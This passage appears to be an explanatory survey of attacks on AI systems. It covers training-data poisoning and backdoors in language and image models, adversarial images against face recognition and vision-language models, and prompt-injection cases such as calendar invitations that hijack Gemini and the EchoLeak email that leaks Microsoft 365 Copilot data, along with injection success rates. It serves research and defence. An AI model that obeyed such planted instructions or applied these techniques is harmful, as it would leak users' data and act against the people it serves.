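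Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. Jagielski and colleagues say backdoors require poisoning a large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%, while Shafahi and colleagues cite a backdoor that required only about 50 poisoned examples.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

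The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Larger models got more training text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with ordinary writing, then had a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it is very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter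 model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This backdoor has a narrow trigger, since the model misbehaves only after one phrase, but anyone who gets a page of random characters will know that something is wrong. A false account number in an otherwise normal answer would be much harder to notice, and this experiment doesn't measure how many poisoned documents it would take to produce one.

Souly and colleagues also tested two less conspicuous outcomes, though not by training models from scratch. First, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Second, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on example conversations) to make it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. For the chatbot, this held even when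 the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The models behaved normally without the trigger and rarely reacted to similar phrases.

A likely explanation is that the clean data contains almost nothing to counteract the poison. In the toy example from the theory section, the attacker had to outnumber the genuine samples of one kind. A trigger phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text has almost no genuine samples to outnumber, however large the training set is. If this is right, 250 documents may not be enough to change what a model says about a famous company. Applying the figure to models much larger than 13 billion parameters is also an extrapolation.

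### One word in an image generator

The amount of clean data does matter when the attacker targets a common word. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned image generators so that prompts produced the wrong thing, such as a cat for "dog". They offered the tool to artists and companies to deter developers from collecting their pictures without permission.

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and most nouns appear in only a small share of the captions. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, Shan and colleagues found that 92% of nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a generator learns about one word therefore has to compete only with the pictures related to that word.

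The attack uses feature collision again. To corrupt "dog", the attacker picks genuine dog photos whose captions are clearly about dogs. The attacker then generates typical cat pictures with an image generator and alters each dog photo slightly until its features match those of a cat picture. A person sees a dog with an accurate caption, but the model learns to associate "dog" with the features of cats.

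Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) in four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new images each. They then generated 1,000 images for each concept and used a separate classifier to label them. An image counted as a success for the attacker if the classifier assigned it to any concept other than the one requested. A "dog" prompt that produced a horse would therefore count, even if the attacker wanted a cat. The classifier assigned less than 8% of the unpoisoned models' images to the wrong concept.

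The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and more than 84% of the time with 200. A cruder attack that just attached the wrong captions to pictures needed 500 to 1,000 images. Shan and colleagues also asked 185 people to rate the generated pictures. The cruder attack's success rate was generally higher when measured by the human ratings than by the classifier.

For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate was consistently about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept. The existing models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 relevant images per concept, but 750 crudely mislabelled ones still spoiled the output 85% of the time. This is probably because the update contained only 100,000 images, so it included few clean images related to the concept to counteract the poison.

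An attacker using Nightshade chooses which prompt to corrupt and what the model draws instead, but not who is affected. If the prompt is "dog", anyone who asks the model for a dog gets the wrong picture. The damage also spreads to related prompts, as when poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons. After about 250 separate attacks on different prompts, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer generate meaningful images of anything, so enough targeted attacks on one model can have the effect of a broad attack.

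### Getting poison into a web-scale training set

To carry out any of these attacks, an outsider first has to get poisoned data into a training set. Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) and examined them on ten popular datasets.

One attack exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the files themselves. When the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and change what later users of the dataset download, without access to the developer's computers. A second attack exploits datasets built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the edit into the dataset, even if volunteers remove it from the site soon afterwards.

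Souly and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues argued an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. In the largest model's training data, 250 documents made up less than a thousandth of that share. To defend against poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset publishers let users check that files haven't changed, and that people who copy a site randomise the order in which they copy pages or wait for moderators to undo bad edits. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

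Wikipedia is only a small part of newer training sets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. They asked instead whether an attacker could poison the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages, and estimated the chance that a comment would get into the training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. When they replaced those comments with poisoned text in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. The chance for a random page is therefore

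0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post on only about 6,300, assuming all the others accept the post.

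That assumption is generous. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so they couldn't measure how many comments a site's spam protection would block. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Poisoned advertisements, which Graf and colleagues tested as an alternative, never reached the training data, because crawlers don't save the part of the page that contains an advert's text.

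### Chosen brands and beliefs, and what survives later training

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant. Poisoned text from the web usually enters during pretraining, so fine-tuning may weaken its effect.

Graf and colleagues tested this with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. They measured the bias by how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model scored a little over 50%. The table gives the increase when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

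| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The bias was about equally strong in models of every size before fine-tuning, but the larger models lost most of it afterwards. The last two figures are too small to mean much, since Graf and colleagues tested only 20 sentence pairs for each pair of brands. The score also doesn't show that a user would ever read a biased recommendation, because it measures probabilities.

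Even the smallest dose tested, 0.001% of tokens, would require about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on about 8 million random pages to get that many into the training data. This dose raised the score by 11 points before fine-tuning and by 2 points after.

Other experiments have found more persistent backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors that made a model write gibberish survived both fine-tuning on example answers and further training on people's preferences. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that backdoors persist when 0.1% of the training data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who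 found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, the opposite of the pattern in the table. Hubinger and colleagues, however, planted their backdoors after pretraining.

The type of poison may explain some of the disagreement. Clean fine-tuning data rarely contain a secret trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it, whereas ordinary conversations could easily affect how the model compares two brands. This is a guess, because no single experiment has compared the two types across model sizes. Triggers can also fade. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they call the earlier findings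 inconclusive.

When an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data directly, less training follows that could remove the effect. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes reasoning models that learned to advertise NordVPN, a privacy service, from poisoned training examples about organic chemistry. Someone searching the data for suspicious material about privacy services might miss these examples. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark, distinguishes between training a model to repeat one fixed name and training it to mention anything from a category, such as any country in Central America. The second better tests whether the model has learned a general preference.

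Changing a model's belief can also make the model worse at unrelated tasks. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on text containing false claims, and their scores on unrelated tests fell sharply. A 3-billion-parameter model given the same amount of extra training on clean text declined much less. A developer who monitors such scores might therefore notice the attack, even without knowing which belief to check.

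An attacker with access to a model's weights can be more precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant chosen medical falsehoods, while the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this on 1,025 false statements. This attack threatens people who download a model from a stranger, but someone who can only post on the web can't carry it out.

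*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) sets out to test whether poisoned web data can make an AI agent take a harmful action after the agent has gone through the whole training process. It notes that earlier attacks on agents were effective but assumed access to a later stage, such as the fine-tuning data or the agent's stored memory, that an ordinary web user can't reach.

### What the attackers could do, and which defences they faced

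The experiments give the attacker very different amounts of knowledge and access.

| Experiment | What the attacker knows | How the poison gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | The weights of the network that the victim reuses | Researchers add images |
| Geiping and colleagues, main tests | The design of the victim's network | Researchers alter images already in the training set |
| Jagielski and colleagues | The network's design, and data similar to the victim's | Researchers add records with false labels |
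| Souly and colleagues | Nothing about the model | Researchers add documents |
| Shan and colleagues, main tests | The part of the model that computes features | Researchers add captioned images |
| Graf and colleagues, comment test | Publicly available filtering tools | Researchers simulate comments and filter them |

Only the experiment in the last row includes the filtering that web data goes through before it enters a training set. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) criticizes research on fine-tuning for a similar omission. Developers often keep only the samples that score well for quality, but most studies assume that every poisoned sample gets in. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but say that whether this is feasible is less well studied.

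Graf and colleagues found that quality filters, which weren't designed to catch poison, removed poisoned comments only slightly more often than genuine ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

Defences that try to detect poisoned data have had mixed results. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training image with those that have the most similar features. A poisoned dog photo whose features match those of a fish will have mostly fish as neighbours, so its label looks suspicious. This is a sensible defence against feature collision, but Geiping and colleagues found that such filters did little better than guessing on their own poisoned images, whose features were distributed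 like those of clean images.

They also tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one sample. Getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points, a loss few companies would accept. Jagielski and colleagues tested four defences against their subpopulation attack, two designed to counter availability poisoning and two to counter backdoors, and found limitations in all of them.

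In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model favour a chosen entity, such as the UK. The data appeared only to teach the model to be concise. The researchers tested defences that included paraphrasing the data, filtering it with a language model that had unrealistically good information, and auditing the finished model. They report that the poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

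A developer can also inspect the finished model for backdoors. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), this inspection requires full access to the model and a small set of clean data. A company that only rents a chatbot through its ordinary interface lacks this access and must rely on the developer's checks.

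## Experiments with altered inputs to predictive and vision models

An attacker who has a copy of a model and can change any pixel of an image can usually get any wrong answer they choose. When the attacker has less freedom, for instance if they must print the change or can't see inside the model, getting a specific wrong answer becomes harder than getting just any wrong answer. Face recognition is a good test of this, since an attacker may want either to go unrecognised (dodging) or to pass as a chosen person (impersonation).

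### Eyeglass frames made with full access

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked both ways. Let x be a photo of the attacker, a, and let δ be the change to its pixels. L(x + δ, c) is a loss that is low when the model gives person c a high probability. To impersonate person t, the attacker looks for

the δ that minimises L(x + δ, t).

To dodge, the attacker looks for

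the δ that maximises L(x + δ, a).

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute how each pixel affects the loss and change the pixels in small steps. These experiments used up to 300 steps.

When the attacker could alter the whole face, dodging and impersonation both succeeded in every attempt, so the test could not show which was harder. Sharif and colleagues then restricted the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of the image. Dodging still worked every time. Impersonation also worked every time against models that recognised 10 or 143 people, but its success rate fell to about 92% against one that recognised 2,622. They suggest that the regions the model assigns to other people may lie between the attacker and the target, so the change has to cross several boundaries.

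All of this happened inside a computer. The whole-face attacks changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, while printing and scanning an image introduced an average error of 22.9. To make frames that someone could wear, the researchers minimised

the sum of L(x + δ, t) over many photos of the wearer + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ).

Using many photos makes the frames work across small changes in pose. The total variation (TV) term penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and the non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these two penalties. Printing a pair of frames cost about $0.22.

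Three of the researchers wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera. The table gives the share of photos in which each attack succeeded. For the last column, the system accepted a match only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold.

| Wearer | People the model knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
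| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, dodging succeeded 96% of the time and impersonation 68%, or 54% with the threshold. Six pairings are too few for the averages to be reliable, but dodging worked for everyone, while impersonation depended heavily on whom the wearer had to imitate. Rejecting a match under the threshold defeats an impersonator but helps someone who wants to go unrecognised.

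Wearer C couldn't avoid being recognized by the smaller model at all until the researchers enlarged the frames to 10% of the image. They suspect the model associated glasses with C, the only person wearing them in its training photos.

### Searching through the ordinary interface

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service, without access to its internal workings. They trained it to recognize ten people. For each photo, it returned the three most likely names, each with a confidence score.

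Dodging took almost no effort, as glasses in random colours worked immediately on several photos. For impersonation, the researchers generated 25 random pairs of glasses, submitted them, and repeatedly adjusted the colours towards those that had raised the target's score. If the target wasn't among the three names, they couldn't use the scores to guide the search, so they first tried to imitate someone who was, hoping the target would then appear in the list.

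Impersonation succeeded in all three runs for each of four pairs of people. The average number of queries per pair ranged from 25 to 134. The researchers never printed these glasses. The search would probably have taken longer against a service that could recognize thousands of people.

### Building the attack on a different model

An attacker who works on a substitute model doesn't need to query the real one, provided that the altered image transfers to it. A targeted attack requires both models to give the answer the attacker chose, whereas a broad attack works even if they give different wrong answers. According to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), targeted transfer is particularly hard because the change has to convey the same chosen meaning across models that process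 images differently.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) measured both goals on commercial chatbots that accept images, known as vision-language models. Its altered images fooled Claude-3.5 in 67% of cases but produced the attacker's chosen content in only 26%. An earlier method, M-Attack, scored 52% and 7% in the same comparison.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-Attack, which applies the idea of feature collision to evasion. The attacker starts with one picture and chooses a second that shows what they want the model to describe. At each of 300 steps, the attacker takes a random crop of the first picture, enlarges it, and adjusts its pixels to bring its features closer to those of the second. Three openly available image encoders compute the features.

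The attack transferred worst without the random cropping, even though the two pictures' features then matched better on the attacker's own encoders. Li and colleagues conclude that the change had become too closely fitted to those encoders.

They tested M-Attack on 100 images. The success rate depended strongly on how far each pixel could move.

| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
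|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 levels | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 levels | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At the largest setting, four earlier targeted methods succeeded between 0% and 48% of the time on the same models. M-Attack also succeeded 94% of the time against o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because it takes place in text and the related models share similar vision components.

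The 29% for Claude-3.5 is four times the figure that *SGHA-Attack* reports for the same method, so success rates from different papers aren't safe to compare. Part of the difficulty is deciding when a model has given the description the attacker chose. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how similar two descriptions were, and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They also listed several keywords for each target picture. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords 82% of the time, at least half 54% of the time, and all of them 13% of the time.

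Newer attacks and newer models show the same problem. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69% on Claude-4.6 and 77% on Claude-4.7, so the low rates on Claude-3.5 did not carry over to these later models. But *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also scored its attack with a similarity threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the success rate was about 12% on Claude Opus 4.6 and between 3% and 5% on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. M-Attack's success rate was at most about 3% on any of them.

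An attacker has a good chance of getting a picture of a cat described loosely as a dog, but usually fails when the description must be exact, such as a particular model of car in a particular street.

An attacker may also want to mislead one chosen model and prevent the attack from transferring to others. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes images that fool an "enemy" face recognition model but leave a "friend" model unaffected.

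### One change for many images

The attacks above make a new change for each picture, or for one person's photos. A universal perturbation is a single change that works on most pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) defines it as a change v, no larger than some limit ξ, for which

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most images x.

To find one, the attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through a collection of images. Whenever an image keeps its original label with v added, the attacker adjusts v enough to change that label while keeping v within the limit. After several passes, v also works on images outside the collection.

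According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), universal perturbations with norms no more than 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers around 80% of the time or more. About 2,000 training images were enough to make one that worked half the time.

A universal perturbation is convenient for a broad attacker, who can prepare it in advance and add it to any picture, but early versions were less useful for a targeted attacker. *CD-UAP* (2020) criticizes existing universal attacks for giving the attacker no control over which classes they hit, and proposes a perturbation designed to affect some classes and not others.

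More recent attacks use a single change that works across many images and produces an outcome the attacker chose. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) presents an attack that makes one perturbation for each target the attacker wants the model to describe. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 86% of the time on the images used to make the perturbation and 62% of the time on new ones. Against Gemini-2.0, it succeeded 57% of the time on new images. An attacker could make the perturbation once and apply it to any number of pictures, without repeating the work for each one.

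### Printed and worn attacks

Physical attacks generally succeed less often than digital ones. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) collected success rates from papers published since 2010 and found that digital attacks had higher rates in every domain where both kinds existed. A language model extracted the records, and the 50 that the researchers checked by hand had an average accuracy score of 0.8, so the general direction is more reliable than any single entry. The digital and physical records can also come from different attacks on different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of printing alone.

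*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) offers a closer comparison because it tested the same attack, using stickers on the face, both digitally and in the physical world. Success at impersonation fell by 50% on average in the physical world. Attackers who looked straight at the camera could hardly fool ArcFace, one of the models, which would make the attack hard to use at an entry gate.

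Eyeglasses did even worse in the 2020 experiments. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) had reported a new and better way of making them, but glasses of this kind fooled the models only digitally and failed when people wore them. The researchers attributed this to the small area of the frames and the much larger sets of faces used to train newer models. The high success rates from 2016 are therefore a poor guide to later systems.

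A worn attack also has to account for the rest of the system. Before a face recognition system compares a face with its records, a separate detector has to find the face in the picture. *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023) found that noise in the shape of eyeglass frames could make the face undetectable, unless the attacker designed the noise for both stages. An undetected face is as good as an unrecognised one for someone avoiding surveillance, but an impersonator needs the system to detect the face so that it can make the comparison.

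### What laboratory attackers get for free

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that evasion research routinely makes this kind of omission. They say researchers give attackers generous access to a model and then require defences to protect the model in isolation, as if nobody monitored the surrounding system.

One example from Eykholt and colleagues is a published attack on a model that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra record requests to disguise an improper one. This requires a copy of the detection model, which hospital IT staff would normally control. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes that the attacker knows roughly 30% of a week's requests, or nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working all seven days would see about 140.

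They also tested whether a defender could spot an attack during preparation. A black-box attacker typically submits many slightly different versions of one image, so they used a detector that remembers the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when it finds near-copies. Against a model already hardened by training on attacked images, the detector stopped 87 out of 100 black-box attacks. It raised no false alarms on about 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. (That test used standard datasets, and real users who upload the same photo twice might well set it off.)

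The attacker can evade this detector by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones. The attack almost always succeeded when more than 35 harmless rounds separated the attack rounds, but it needed far more queries, and the attacker had to guess the length of the detector's memory.

The tests covered only attackers who accept any wrong label. Monitoring should be a bigger obstacle to attackers who need a particular label, because impersonators on Face++ needed dozens of queries, while some dodgers needed only one. Monitoring does nothing against M-Attack, since the attacker prepares the image entirely on other models. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also use innocent queries to train a substitute model and then work offline.

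The argument for assuming a powerful, well-informed attacker is based on the record of failed defences. Eykholt and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who found that most proposed defences only hid the information an attacker would use to search for an effective change to the input, and that attackers could easily work around this. On this view, it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". A defence fails if even one attack works. Testing against a well-informed attacker also exposes defences that work only until someone learns how they operate.

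This is a good reason to use worst-case tests when deciding whether a model can withstand attack without other protection. Eykholt and colleagues reply that security normally comes from several imperfect layers, and that a measure that only slows attackers can give the defender time to respond. They seem right about deployed systems, though a company can rely only on the layers it has.

Their criticism matters more for estimating how often attacks happen. A worst-case test assumes that the attacker already has the access, knowledge and motive, which largely determine whether anyone attacks. The real phishers and fraudsters whom Eykholt and colleagues discuss mostly used cruder methods, such as blurring and cropping images. M-Attack's 95% success rate on GPT-4o gives developers a reason not to trust the model's description of a stranger's picture, but it doesn't measure how many altered pictures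 people have sent.

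## Experiments with text planted for a chosen user or question

An attacker can mislead someone's AI assistant with a few sentences in an email, a calendar entry or a product review, without having to compute a faint change to an image. The attacker can aim the text at one person by choosing where to put it.

### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes in the same text. For each request, the assistant's software joins the developer's rules, the user's question and any documents or search results into one text, called the context, and the model generates its reply from all of it. Developers mark the different parts and train the model to follow instructions from only some of them, but this training only makes the model more likely to do so, and the software doesn't enforce it.

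Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express a successful injection as an approximate equation. If I is the instructions, D the material the agent has read and A the attacker's text, then

model(I, D + A) ≈ model(I + A, D).

In other words, the model responds to text hidden in a document almost as if it were part of the instructions.

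### A calendar invitation that turned on a boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant through ordinary emails, shared files and calendar invitations. The attacker needs a laptop and the victim's email address, but no inside knowledge of Gemini.

The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar without their accepting it, unless they have chosen a stricter setting. An invitation from a spouse, boss or colleague may appear even under the stricter settings, because the victim has dealt with them before.

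The attack starts only when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar component then fetches the event titles, including the planted one, and passes them to the central model, which replies to the victim. Only the central model can start other components, such as the one that controls home appliances. The planted text gets around this restriction with an instruction to wait until the victim types a common word such as "thanks". If the victim then thanks Gemini for the list of meetings, the boiler turns on.

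The same method turned on lights, opened windows, deleted a calendar event and started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. It also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. Launching other apps worked only on Android. Victims would probably notice an open window or an unexpected video call, but would have little reason to suspect that an invitation had caused it.

An attacker needs only the victim's email address to deliver the attack, but to open a window, the attacker must also know that the victim has one connected to Gemini. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, found no reconnaissance stage in the attack and noted that it may not run, because it depends on the victim asking about the calendar.

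Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and ran all their experiments on their own accounts. They rate nearly every scenario "very likely", but the rating averages scores for things like the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. It therefore measures how easy the attack is, not how many people have tried it.

They also point out that an attacker can reach more people just by sending more invitations. Herley's targeted attackers had to work for each victim, whereas this attack can target a named person with almost no extra effort. Profiting from it may still take work, since a burglar who uses it to open a window has to be at the house to get in.

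The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. That June, Google said in a statement that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. On the same scale as before, Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of defences would make the attacks "unlikely", but they did not base this estimate on a new test.

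### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025) describes how the attack worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

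The email first had to get past a filter for injected instructions. The attackers worded it as advice to the employee and never mentioned AI, and the filter let it through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email in response to a question from the employee. The attacker could research the victim and guess their questions, but Ravia says this works relatively poorly. Aim Labs instead wrote the chosen victim a long email with sections on many office topics, such as staff leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions.

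Once Copilot had read the email, the planted text directed it to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and that the email also instructed Copilot not to mention it as a source.

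*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that worked only if the employee clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024. EchoLeak required no click, though the employee still had to use Copilot.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It also says that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but the attackers were researchers, although the product was real.

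*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the tool search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The tool sent the data from its own server, so a company monitoring its own computers might have found no trace of the attack. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users either.

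### How often current agents follow planted instructions

A demonstration shows that an attack was possible on one version of a product. Developers estimate how reliably such attacks work by running many of them against a model. They report either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
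|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with each model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 results from the July 2026 system card. TechFeed, a technology news site, gives the single-attempt rates for the last two rows.

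If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk for any one victim's assistant.

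A patient attacker can open an account with the same assistant, test different wordings there and send the victim only the one that worked. The success rate for repeated attempts may therefore be the better guide to how likely that single email is to work, although the victim's own files and settings could still make it fail.

The results also depend on what the agent is doing. The attacks that often succeeded when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Safeguards outside the model help somewhat. VentureBeat reports that they lowered the 200-attempt success rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, and the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.0% to 2.1%. In browser tests on Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured a drop from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment in that test, but the percentages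 are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one did.

Opus 5 did much better in the browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

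Anthropic's models scored best on the newer Gray Swan test, which Anthropic helped develop along with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases, compared with 30% and 44% for the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6.

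### Forging facts instead of giving orders

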